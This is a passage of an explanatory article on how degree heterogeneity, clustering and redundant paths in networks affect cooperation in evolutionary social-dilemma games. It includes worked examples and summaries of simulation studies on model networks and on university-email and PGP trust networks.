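# How unequal connections and a lack of alternative paths affect cooperation in social dilemmas on networks

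## The games, the networks and the rules for copying

Evolutionary game theory on networks studies who ends up cooperating when people interact only with their neighbours in a network and copy the neighbours who do well. Cooperating means giving up something to benefit someone else. If everybody met everybody, those who took such benefits without returning them would do better, and the theory predicts that cooperation would die out. Yet cooperation is common, both among microbes and in human societies. One of several proposed explanations, called network reciprocity, is the pattern of who meets whom. According to *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* (Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues, 2020), network reciprocity requires only that players meet a limited set of partners repeatedly and can adjust their behaviour to how those partners behave and perform.

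The idea became popular in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a grid, had each one copy its most successful neighbour, and found that cooperators could survive. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) describes the survivors as islands. A few adjacent cooperators form a compact block and earn high payoffs from each other, and defectors erode the block only if the payoff for defecting is high enough.

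Real social networks are less regular than grids, and in some of them a strategy stops spreading at bottlenecks called topological traps. *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks* (Roca, Lozano and colleagues, 2010) attributes these traps to links between poorly and well connected people that have no alternative path around them. The traps protect cooperation where defection would otherwise win, but they also block it where it would otherwise spread to everyone.

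### Four games from two numbers

In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. The other two payoffs can vary. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S (for "sucker") and the defector gets T (for "temptation").

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | S |
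| Player defects | T | 0 |

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, vary S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2. If S is below 0, cooperating is risky, because a cooperator who meets a defector does worse than if both had defected. If T is above 1, players are tempted to exploit a cooperator. A game can have the risk, the temptation, both or neither, and each of these four cases has its own name and standard story.

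In the Harmony game, players have no incentive to defect, whether the other player cooperates or defects. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Interdependent Decisions* illustrates it with two feuding neighbours who are building a fence between their yards when a favourite sports programme comes on. If they finish the fence together, each gets 10. If one leaves to watch, that neighbour gets 8 and the one who finishes alone gets 3. If both leave, each gets 1. Each does better by staying whatever the other does (10 rather than 8, or 3 rather than 1), so even feuding neighbours cooperate out of self-interest.

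*Evolutionary game theory*, a 2009 review by the same three physicists, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, gives the stories for the other three games. The Stag Hunt goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If they share a stag, each gets 6. If one goes after a hare while the other waits for the stag, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both go after hares, each gets 2. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a reliable partner, so the only difficulty is trust.

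In the Snowdrift game, which biologists call Hawk-Dove, two people are stuck at opposite ends of a blocked road. Each would rather the other cleared it, but clearing it alone is better than leaving it blocked. With payoffs of 3 for sharing the work, 5 for letting the other person do it, 1 for doing it alone and 0 if the road stays blocked, each player is tempted to leave the work to the other, but there is no risk that shovelling alone will turn out worse than if neither had shovelled.

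In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police separate two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for incriminating the other. Cooperating means keeping quiet. Each suspect gets a payoff of 3 if both keep quiet and 1 if both talk. If only one talks, that suspect gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each therefore does better by talking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both talk.

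These stories can be put on the S–T scale by subtracting the payoff for mutual defection from all four payoffs, then dividing the results by the new payoff for mutual cooperation. For the fence, this gives S = (3 − 1)/9 and T = (8 − 1)/9.

What happens in each game when everyone meets everyone? Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S in an average meeting and a defector earns xT, so the cooperator's advantage is

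S + x(1 − S − T).

The standard model, the replicator equation, makes x change at the rate x(1 − x) times this advantage. It assumes an infinitely large population in which people meet at random and nobody changes strategy spontaneously. The advantage is a straight line in x, equal to S when there are no cooperators and to 1 − T when there are only cooperators, so the signs at the two ends settle the matter. In Harmony both ends are positive and cooperators always gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are negative. In the other two games the line crosses zero at

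x = S/(S + T − 1),

and the direction of the crossing makes all the difference. In the Stag Hunt the line rises, so a population slightly above the mixed point moves further up and a population slightly below it moves further down: the point is unstable. In Snowdrift the line falls, and the population returns to the mixed point from either side.

| Game | Range | S and T in the story | Outcome when everyone meets everyone |
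|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | S > 0, T < 1 | 0.22 and 0.78 | All cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | S < 0, T < 1 | −0.25 and 0.75 | All cooperate if more than x do so at the start, otherwise all defect (here x = 1/2) |
| Snowdrift | S > 0, T > 1 | 0.33 and 1.67 | A lasting mixture with a share x of cooperators (here x = 1/3) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | S < 0, T > 1 | −0.5 and 2 | All defect |

When everyone interacts with everyone else, Snowdrift is the only one of the four games in which a mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts. If a Stag Hunt on a network settles with some regions cooperating and others defecting, something about the network is preventing either strategy from taking over.

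### Eight people and nine links

A network consists of nodes (here, people) and links between pairs of them. In a network of eight people, for example, Ana is linked to Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva and Finn. Ben and Cleo are also linked to each other. Dan and Eva aren't, but both are linked to Gita. Hugo is linked only to Finn.

The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. Ana has degree 5, Hugo has degree 1 and everybody else has degree 2. Boucherie (2025), in *Geometry & Geography of Complex Networks*, gives the mean degree as twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes, which here is 18/8 = 2.25. Ana is the hub of this network and Hugo is a leaf, a node with a single neighbour. Degree heterogeneity means large differences in degree within one network. A simple measure of it is the variance of the degrees, which is about 1.2 here and would be zero if the same eight people formed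 a ring, each with two neighbours.

Clustering is the extent to which a node's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. The network here has one triangle, Ana–Ben–Cleo. Mark Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* describes two ways to measure clustering. The first divides three times the number of triangles by the number of triples, where a triple is a person together with two of their neighbours. Ana is at the centre of ten triples, Hugo of none and each of the others of one, so the result is 3/16, or 0.19. The second finds the fraction of each person's triples that form triangles, then averages over everyone. Ana scores 1/10, Ben and Cleo score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.26.

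The gap can be very large, because the average over people gives a lot of weight to those with few neighbours. For a map of the Internet with 10,697 nodes, Newman lists clustering of 0.035 by the count of triples and 0.39 by the average, so whether the network counts as strongly clustered depends on the measure used.

Redundant paths are alternative routes between two parts of a network, so no single node or link is essential to connecting them. If the link between Ana and Dan is cut, Dan can still reach Ana through Gita and Eva, but cutting the link between Ana and Finn separates Finn and Hugo from everyone else. Redundancy differs from clustering, since the square Ana–Dan–Gita–Eva provides alternative routes but contains no triangles.

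Roca and colleagues measure the lack of redundancy in real networks by counting the nodes outside what they call 2-components, sets in which every node has links to at least two others in the set. In the small network, only Finn and Hugo are outside. The measure is rough because Ana, Ben and Dan all count as well connected, even though everything that passes between Ben and Dan must go through Ana.

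### One round of the simulation

At the start, the program makes each player a cooperator or a defector at random, with even odds. Then it repeats the same round many times:

1. Every player plays the game once with each neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them. Nobody can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another.
2. Every player adds up what they earned. This sum is the accumulated payoff.
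3. Every player compares payoffs with the neighbours and picks a strategy for the next round by a fixed copying rule.
4. All of them switch at the same moment, and the payoffs go back to zero.

Under unconditional imitation, also known as "follow the best", a player looks at all the neighbours and copies the one with the highest payoff, provided that payoff is strictly higher than the player's own. Chance plays no part after the starting draw. Under the replicator rule, player i picks one neighbour j at random. If j earned no more than i, nothing happens. Otherwise i copies j with probability

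p = (π_j − π_i)/Φ, where Φ = max(k_i, k_j) × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)].

Here π is accumulated payoff and k is degree. The bracket is the largest payoff gap that one link can produce between two players, and multiplying it by the larger degree keeps p from exceeding 1. The name fits because the rule reproduces the replicator equation in a large, fully connected population.

Neither rule allows mistakes or experiments. A player can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already uses, so a uniform population stays uniform, and a local standoff can last forever.

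Roca and colleagues ran each game for 10,000 rounds. Where the population had not become uniform, they measured the cooperation level as the average share of cooperators over the last tenth of the run. They varied S and T in steps of 0.05, which makes 1,681 games, and repeated each one 100 times from fresh random starts. They also checked that updating players at different moments, instead of all at once, gives very similar results. Run length matters. In their 2008 study of grids, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez reject some widely cited earlier results for rules that involve chance because, they argue, those simulations stopped more than ten times too early.

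### The same round by hand

Suppose the eight people play a Stag Hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, which puts the mixed point at −0.6/(−1) = 0.6. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Finn start as cooperators, and Dan, Eva, Gita and Hugo start as defectors. The starting share of cooperators is therefore 0.5, which is below the mixed point.

If all eight met each other, each cooperator would earn 3 × 1 + 4 × (−0.6) = 0.6 and each defector would earn 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Under unconditional imitation, all four cooperators would copy a defector, and cooperation would disappear after one round.

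The payoffs are different on the network. Ana has three cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones, so she earns 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Ben and Cleo earn 2 each. Dan and Eva each earn 0.6 by exploiting Ana and nothing from Gita. Finn earns 1 from Ana and loses 0.6 to Hugo, for a total of 0.4, while Hugo earns 0.6 from Finn. Gita, with two defecting neighbours, earns 0.

Under unconditional imitation, Dan's best neighbour is Ana, who earned 1.8 against Dan's 0.6, so Dan becomes a cooperator, and so does Eva. Finn also copies Ana and keeps cooperating. Gita's best neighbours, Dan and Eva, were defecting when they earned 0.6, so Gita keeps defecting. Hugo's only neighbour earned less than Hugo, so Hugo doesn't change either. After one round, six of the eight cooperate.

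Much of this depends on adding up payoffs across neighbours. If the players compared averages per neighbour, Ana would have 0.36 and Hugo 0.6, and Finn would copy Hugo and defect. The results can also depend on the convention that mutual defection pays exactly 0. Adding 1 to every payoff in the game raises Finn's total by 2 and Hugo's by only 1, which puts Finn ahead (2.4 against 1.6) and turns Hugo into a cooperator. Such a constant changes nothing under either rule when all degrees are equal, but when they are unequal it favours players with more neighbours.

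With the replicator rule, the same round is slower and less certain, and usually nobody switches. Dan has an even chance of picking Ana. If that happens, Φ = 5 × 1.6 = 8 and the probability of copying is (1.8 − 0.6)/8 = 0.15, so Dan's overall probability of switching is 7.5 per cent, as is Eva's. Finn can now become a defector, even though one of Finn's two neighbours is the cooperating hub. Half the time Finn picks Hugo, who earned 0.2 more. Φ is then 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which makes Finn's overall probability of switching about 3 per cent.

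## Model networks with hubs: the case that heterogeneity favours cooperation

Ana won over two defectors in the eight-person Stag Hunt because she collected payoffs from five neighbours while they collected from two. If hubs have this advantage generally, cooperation should do better in networks whose degrees differ widely. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) tested this with 10,000 simulated players in the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Prisoner's Dilemma games. Players added up their payoffs and copied neighbours by the replicator rule. Half of the players cooperated at the start. Each result is an average over 100 runs, measured after 10,000 rounds.

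### Four ways to connect 10,000 players

In the reference case, everyone plays with everyone. The other three networks have a mean degree of 4. Santos and colleagues built the mildly heterogeneous network by giving each player a number of link ends, roughly the same for most players, and joining the ends in random pairs.

The remaining two networks are scale-free, which means that the share of players with degree k is proportional to a power of k. Here the share is proportional to k⁻³, so doubling the degree divides it by eight. The share falls more slowly than in a bell curve, so a few players can have very many neighbours.

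The best-known method for building such a network comes from the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. It starts with a few nodes and adds one at a time. Each new node links to m different existing nodes, choosing node i with a probability equal to i's degree divided by the sum of all degrees. If a ninth person joined the eight-person network with one link, it would go to Ana with probability 5/18 (28 per cent) and to Hugo with probability 1/18 (6 per cent). Well-connected nodes therefore gain still more links, and the oldest nodes become the hubs. With m = 1 the method can produce a tree, a network without loops. With m = 2 it gives the mean degree of 4, because each new node adds two links and every link has two ends. In a large network of this kind, half the nodes have just two neighbours, while about six in every 10,000 have 100 or more.

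The fourth network is a shuffled version of the Barabási–Albert one. Santos and colleagues used degree-preserving randomisation, repeatedly picking two links and exchanging their ends, so every player kept the same number of neighbours but got different ones.

| Network | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | Cooperators win if S is above T − 1, otherwise defectors do | Lasting mixture | All defect |
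| Mildly heterogeneous | Cooperators also resist at some values of S below T − 1 | More cooperators; defectors outweigh them only at high T | Cooperators survive in part of the range |
| Scale-free, shuffled | Cooperators survive below T − 1, in places alongside defectors | Cooperators dominate at every T | Both strategies survive over a wider range |
| Barabási–Albert | Cooperators take over where the strategies coexisted on the shuffled network | Defectors disappear throughout | Cooperators hold out at still lower values of S |

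Cooperation increases from each row to the next in all three games, and even mild heterogeneity raises it visibly. On the scale-free networks, the temptation to defect loses most of its effect, but a negative S still seriously hinders cooperation. Santos and colleagues found the same pattern in populations of 100 to 100,000 players, and when players updated at different moments instead of all at once.

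The last two rows matter most for the question of bottlenecks because the two networks have exactly the same degrees, so any difference between them must come from who is linked to whom. Santos and colleagues attribute the difference to the links between hubs. Random long-distance links prevent cooperators from gathering in compact groups, which hurts them when S is negative. In a Barabási–Albert network, the oldest nodes are the largest hubs and are linked to each other, so cooperators on hubs can still form such a group.

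The coexistence of cooperators and defectors in the Stag Hunt is also striking, because no mixture of the two lasts in that game when everyone interacts with everyone else. It could reflect coordination failure. However, an average over 100 runs cannot show whether the two strategies coexist within individual runs, because it could be the same if some runs ended in full cooperation and others in full defection.

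### Why a cooperating hub lasts

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, in which half of each player's neighbours defect. A cooperator with 20 neighbours earns 10 − 5 = 5. A defector with four neighbours earns 2 × 1.5 = 3, and a cooperator with four earns 2 − 1 = 1. The richest player is a defector with 20 neighbours, who earns 15. But that lead destroys itself:

1. The defecting hub spreads its strategy first. When a cooperator with four neighbours picks this hub for comparison, the probability of copying is (15 − 1)/(20 × 2) = 0.35. When a defector with four neighbours picks the cooperating hub, it is only (5 − 3)/40 = 0.05.
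2. Each neighbour who turns to defection takes 1.5 off the defecting hub's payoff. Once all 20 defect, the hub earns nothing.
3. Each neighbour who turns to cooperation replaces a loss of 0.5 with a gain of 1 for the cooperating hub. Its payoff climbs by 1.5 each time, up to 20.
4. If the two hubs are neighbours, the defecting one can now copy the cooperating one. The cooperating hub is ahead as soon as it has at least seven more cooperating neighbours than its rival.
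5. The players who followed their hub into defection now follow it into cooperation.

This works only if the hubs don't compare payoffs too early, when the defector is ahead by 15 to 5. A hub with 20 neighbours picks any particular one of them in only one round out of 20 on average. At the opening payoffs, the cooperating hub has about a 1 per cent chance per round of copying the defecting hub, while each small cooperator next to the defecting hub has about a 9 per cent chance. By the time the hubs compare payoffs, the defecting hub's neighbours have usually copied it, which lowers its payoff.

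A single run in Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, illustrates the last two steps. With T = 1.5 and S = 0, the last defecting hub kept defecting for around 16,000 time steps. When a cooperating hub converted it, the share of cooperators rose sharply because its neighbours switched to cooperation too. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, counted how often players switched strategies. Players with few neighbours switched most, while hubs settled on cooperation early and kept cooperating.

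*Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, 2007) examines which players end up cooperating for good. It follows 4,000 individual players on Barabási–Albert networks and on random graphs, where every pair of players has the same chance of a link. It sets S = 0, the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. Over the 10,000 rounds after the overall level of cooperation had settled, some players always cooperated, some always defected, and the others kept switching.

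On the Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed one connected core that included the hubs. The permanent defectors sat in several separate groups. On the random graphs, the permanent cooperators broke up into several cores as T increased, and more of them were in direct contact with players who switched.

A core of cooperators is stable if its members earn enough from each other that no neighbouring defector earns more than they do. With S = 0, a cooperator with 12 cooperating neighbours earns 12, so at T = 1.5 a neighbouring defector needs more than eight cooperating neighbours to earn more. The players around a core's edge keep switching strategies, so the border between cooperators and defectors continues to move.

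The core doesn't depend much on the initial share of cooperators. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007) varied this share in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* and always found a single core on Barabási–Albert networks. Above T = 1.7, every player whose degree exceeded a certain value cooperated permanently, and almost nobody below it did. On random graphs with a high T, cooperation survived only if the initial share was above a threshold, but on Barabási–Albert networks any initial share was enough. On networks built to fall between the two types, cooperation rose smoothly with heterogeneity.

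Cooperation also depends on the hubs' initial strategies. Brask and Brask (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators*, placed the initial cooperators on the best-connected positions. This increased cooperation on standard scale-free networks but not on standard random ones. When they rewired random networks so that players of similar degree were neighbours, the same placement produced high levels of cooperation, sometimes higher than on scale-free networks. The sparse areas between groups of players of similar degree stopped defection from spreading, but a few defectors placed inside the cooperating groups undid this protection.

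When a few hubs decide the outcome, chance matters more. If each player is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector, a network with three dominant hubs will start with defectors in all three in one run out of eight. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma at many levels of heterogeneity. They found that large networks need some heterogeneity for cooperation to be viable, and that cooperation withstands the widest range of dilemmas at intermediate levels. Beyond those levels, the outcome depends increasingly on how a few influential players start. Poncela and colleagues found no such peak, but they measured the average level of cooperation, which can be high even if individual runs end very differently.

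### Total payoffs or payoffs per link

The cooperating hub in the example earns 5 and the small defector earns 3, so the defector may copy the hub. But the hub earns only 0.25 per link, while the defector earns 0.75. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector always earns more per link than a cooperator with the same share of cooperating neighbours, just as when everyone meets everyone. The cooperator can earn more in total only by having more links, and in this example it needs more than 12.

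Szolnoki and colleagues tested how much of the hub advantage survives when players compare payoffs per link. They gave each player the payoff

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is the accumulated payoff and k the degree, and moved α from 1 (totals) to 0 (averages). With totals, cooperators dominated over the whole range of T from 1 to 2. As α fell, cooperation fell steadily. With pure averages it was practically extinct above T = 1.2, about as on a network where all degrees are equal.

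More surprisingly, as cooperation collapsed, hubs still cooperated most of the time until α was very close to 0, so even a slight reward for extra links was enough for cooperators to occupy them. But the hubs changed strategy more and more often, and a hub that keeps switching cannot keep its neighbours cooperating. At α = 0 the direction of copying reversed, and strategies spread from players with few neighbours to players with many.

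Whether payoffs should be summed or averaged over a player's links depends on what a link represents. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, give reasons for both. Someone with many contacts probably spends less time with each one, and contacts take effort to maintain, both of which favour averaging. But people with many contacts have managed to acquire and keep them, and averaging removes the benefit of having done so. Averaging also leaves a cooperating hub vulnerable to any defecting neighbour whose only link is to the hub, since that neighbour gets the highest possible average payoff.

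Luthi and colleagues also make a more technical objection to total payoffs, which concerns the effect that turned Hugo into a cooperator when every payoff rose by 1. Adding a constant β to every payoff adds β(k_j − k_i) to the difference between the totals of players j and i, but it has no effect in the standard replicator equation. Santos and colleagues state in a footnote that such a shift doesn't affect their copying rule, but this is true only between players of equal degree.

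Adding a constant to every payoff, or subtracting one, can change cooperation a lot. Luthi and colleagues ran Snowdrift games with 4,900 players. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks had less cooperation than grids. When they added 1, scale-free networks had hardly more cooperation than random graphs, and the results varied widely from run to run. Raising payoffs could reduce cooperation because it may help defecting hubs. If mutual defection pays 1 instead of 0, a defecting hub with 20 defecting neighbours earns 20, and its neighbours have less reason to switch to cooperation.

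Their remedy is to subtract from each link's payoff the amount a player could guarantee by playing safe. This is the payoff for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and S in Snowdrift. Adding a constant to every payoff then no longer changes the result, but hubs can still earn more than others. With this correction, scale-free networks still had more cooperation than random graphs, though less than with plain totals. On the scale that Santos and colleagues use, mutual defection has a payoff of 0, so the correction changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Their results in those two games therefore rest on the assumption that a link between two defectors is worth the same to them as no link.

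Masuda tested what happens when each player pays a cost h for every link, whatever the outcome of the game. In the example with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the cooperating hub then earns 5 − 20h and the small defector 3 − 4h, so the hub loses its lead when h reaches an eighth of the reward for mutual cooperation. Masuda's simulations used 5,000 players with a mean degree of 8 and S = 0. Below h = 0.24, scale-free networks kept their full advantage over networks in which everyone has eight neighbours. At h = 0.3 they kept it only for T up to 1.4, at h = 0.6 only up to 1.1, and at h = 1 they lost it altogether. Where all degrees were equal, the cost made no difference. Luthi and colleagues' results agree with Masuda's on costs, but Masuda found that the advantage survived when links carried a bonus instead, which fits poorly with what Luthi and colleagues found after adding 1.

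*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2013) gives the best defence of using players' total payoffs rather than their averages. Averaging means that players with different numbers of neighbours are playing different games. In a star, where one hub is linked to many leaves, mutual cooperation between the hub and a leaf is worth 1 to the leaf but only a small fraction of that to the hub, which divides the payoff by its number of neighbours. With totals, everyone plays the same game, but some play it more often. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that only totals allow a fair comparison between networks.

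They also question the convention that everyone plays each neighbour once before anyone reconsiders their strategy. Heterogeneous networks support more cooperation than homogeneous ones if players play few games between decisions, but the difference almost vanishes if they play many, even when each player's payoffs are totalled.

The choice between total and average payoffs matters less in dense networks, at least when cooperators are rare at the start. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) studies this case and reports that as the mean degree rises, cooperation falls with total payoffs and rises with average payoffs, so the gap narrows. Players with few neighbours also have much more influence on whether cooperation spreads when payoffs are averaged.

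### Exact results for weak selection

Simulations cover only the networks somebody has tried. Exact formulas exist for arbitrary networks, but only in the limit of weak selection, where payoffs barely affect who copies whom. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) studies a game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, and players average their payoffs over their links. In each step a random player gives up their strategy and adopts a neighbour's, with a slight preference for neighbours who earn more. Since players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, the population always ends up with a single strategy, so the theory cannot describe a network that stays divided. It determines whether a single cooperator in a population of N takes over with a probability above 1/N, which would be its chance if payoffs didn't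 matter.

Allen and colleagues trace strategies back in time. Every player got their strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of their own neighbours, so each line of descent is a random walk through the network. Where two players' walks meet, their strategies have a common source. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times two walks take to meet if they start one, two or three random steps apart. Players whose walks meet sooner tend to be more alike.

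A cooperator competes with players two steps away, because both are neighbours of the person who is about to choose a new strategy. The cooperator bears an extra cost in proportion to t₂. In return, it has neighbours who are more likely to cooperate than its rival's neighbours, who are three steps away from it. This extra benefit is proportional to t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperation if the benefit is larger, that is, if t₃ is greater than t₁ and

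b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

When everyone in a large population has k neighbours, this reduces to b/c > k. On a star, a walk alternates between the hub and the leaves, so after three steps it is at the same type of node as after one. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. But linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 5/2, and linking the stars through two leaves lowers it to 3. In a cluster of many stars whose hubs are all linked to each other, the threshold is 3/2, less than the mean degree of 2. An extremely heterogeneous network can thus be the worst structure for cooperation or one of the best, depending on how its hubs connect.

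Maciejewski and colleagues solved the star exactly for a rule in which players compare themselves with one random neighbour. On a large star, cooperation never gains an advantage if payoffs are averaged, but it does if they are totalled and T − S is below 2, or equivalently if b/c is above 3. The example with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 is on that boundary.

In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) extended the averaged theory to any two-strategy game on any network, including games that change from round to round. They found that a star can support cooperation even with averaged payoffs if its players sometimes play Snowdrift instead. A defecting hub is weaker in Snowdrift because mutual defection is the worst outcome.

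Most networks lie between these special cases. Allen and colleagues computed thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players and found that 71 per cent can support cooperation if the benefit is large enough. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, report that with averaged payoffs and the same mean degree, heterogeneous networks have higher thresholds than homogeneous ones, the opposite of what Santos and colleagues found with total payoffs. Heterogeneous networks have the lower thresholds when each link's strength is one divided by the product of the two players' degrees. In the eight-person network, the link between Ana and Finn would have a strength of 1/10 and the link between Finn and Hugo 1/2. This gives hubs less influence and pairs at the edge of the network more, which agrees with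 Allen and colleagues' finding that strong ties between pairs of players help cooperation most.

A threshold shows where selection begins to help a lone cooperator but not how much it helps, so *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by thresholds alone.

Totals do not always rescue cooperation, either. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, add up payoffs but let players often change strategy for reasons unrelated to the game, as people in experiments appear to do. Under weak selection, cooperators are then in the majority if

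T − S < (κ − 1)/(κ + 1),

where κ is halfway between the mean degree and the average degree of people's neighbours. In the eight-person network those two numbers are 2.25 and 2.875, so κ is 2.56 and the limit is 0.44. If degrees were all equal to the same mean of 2.25, the limit would be 0.38. Heterogeneity helps, but the limit is below 1 on every network, and T − S is always above 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When such changes are rare, cooperation can prevail in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the more heterogeneous networks.

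Heterogeneity may matter in who learns from whom as well as in who plays with whom. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) separates the two and gives an exact threshold for cooperation when people learn from only some of their game partners. Unequal degrees in the learning network lower this threshold.

Even a full list of degrees doesn't determine the result. Suppose one player has three neighbours, two players have two, and three have one. They can form a centre with three arms of lengths one, one and three, or one, two and two. Allen and colleagues found that these two arrangements have different thresholds.

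## University email and encryption keys: two real networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on two real networks of people who had been in contact. As the temptation to defect rose, cooperation collapsed on one network but hardly changed on the other. The statistics physicists usually report for a whole network looked similar for the two, so Lozano and colleagues searched for the cause at what they call the mesoscopic scale, in groups larger than one person's circle but much smaller than the network.

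### Two records of personal contact

The first network comes from email at the Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona, Spain. Guimerà, Danon and colleagues, in *Self-similar community structure in organisations*, collected the messages that about 1,700 staff and graduate students sent each other in the first three months of 2002. They discarded any message with more than 50 recipients and linked two people only if each had written to the other. This left one connected network of 1,133 people. The simulations leave out the rest, who were isolated or in pairs.

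The second network records trust between users of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting messages. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. But anyone can create a key under someone else's name, so users sign the keys of people whose identity they vouch for. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues (2004), in *Models of social networks based on social distance attachment*, used this "web of trust" to test a model of how acquaintances form. Serrano and Boguñá, in *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties*, kept a link only if both users had signed each other's keys, which gives a network of 57,243 users, 10,680 of them in the largest connected part.

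Lozano and colleagues preferred these two networks to the better-known networks of film actors or scientific co-authors because two people can appear on the same paper without ever having spoken.

| | Email network | PGP network |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Mean degree | 9.62 | 4.55 |
| Share of people with degree k | Proportional to e^(−k/9.2) | Proportional to k^(−2.63) below 40 neighbours and k^(−4) above |
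| Clustering, averaged over people | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Assortativity | 0.078 | 0.238 |

In the email network, the share of people with a given degree, or number of neighbours, halves with every six or so extra neighbours, so there are no very large hubs. In the PGP network, the share falls by a factor of about six each time the degree doubles, and by a factor of 16 above 40 neighbours. The best-connected PGP users have around 200 neighbours.

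Assortativity is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link. It is positive if well-connected people tend to know each other, negative if they mostly know people with few neighbours, and close to zero if who knows whom doesn't depend on degree. In the eight-person network it is −0.31, because all five of Ana's neighbours have a degree of only 2.

The two networks have nearly equal average clustering, but people with the same degree are more clustered in the PGP network. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Community connectivity and heterogeneity*, a follow-up on the same two networks, fitted curves of clustering against degree. On these curves, the clustering of someone with ten neighbours is about 0.49 in the PGP network and 0.26 in the email network, and the gap is the same at every degree. The PGP average is probably so low because leaves, who have no pairs of neighbours,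 count as zero. Serrano and Boguñá, who correct for leaves, put the clustering of the PGP network at 0.5. If leaves explain why the average is lower than this, roughly four or five in ten PGP users are leaves, and under unconditional imitation a leaf has only one person to copy.

### Opposite responses to temptation

Lozano and colleagues set S to 0 and varied T from 1 to 2. They found similar results with a slightly negative S, which makes the game a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the players started as cooperators, and everyone used unconditional imitation with accumulated payoffs. After 750 rounds, they averaged the share of cooperators over the next 500. They repeated this 1,000 times for each value of T.

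On the email network, the cooperation level fell from almost 100 per cent when T was just above 1 to about 15 per cent when T was close to 2. On the PGP network, it varied by at most 10 per cent over the whole range, except at T = 2. There, a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns as much as a cooperator with two, which may matter a lot in a network where so many people have only one or two neighbours. At many values of T, some players kept switching strategies, and more did so on the email network.

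Could the difference come from the degrees alone? Lozano and colleagues shuffled both networks by degree-preserving randomisation and ran the game again. The two shuffled networks gave very similar cooperation levels, although people in one have on average twice as many neighbours as in the other. So the contrast between the real networks must come mostly from who has links to whom. Set against its own shuffled version, each real network behaves like this:

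| | Low temptation | High temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Email network | More cooperation than when shuffled | Less cooperation than when shuffled |
| PGP network | Less cooperation than when shuffled | More cooperation than when shuffled |

The PGP row is the first sign that the same network structure can hold cooperation back when the temptation to defect is low and protect it when temptation is high. In the email network, whatever lets cooperation reach nearly everyone at low temptation also seems to let defection spread as temptation rises. Shuffling the links can't identify which feature is responsible, because it destroys triangles, assortativity and tightly knit groups all at once.

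The PGP result was stable for initial shares of cooperators from 30 to 70 per cent. The contrast between the two networks also remained under a different copying rule, proportional update, in which chance plays a part. Under that rule, cooperation fell more abruptly on the email network and declined somewhat more steeply on the PGP network.

### Communities and local hubs

A community is a set of people with many links among themselves and few to anyone else. To find communities, Lozano and colleagues looked for the division of each network with the highest modularity,

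Q = Σ (e_r − a_r²).

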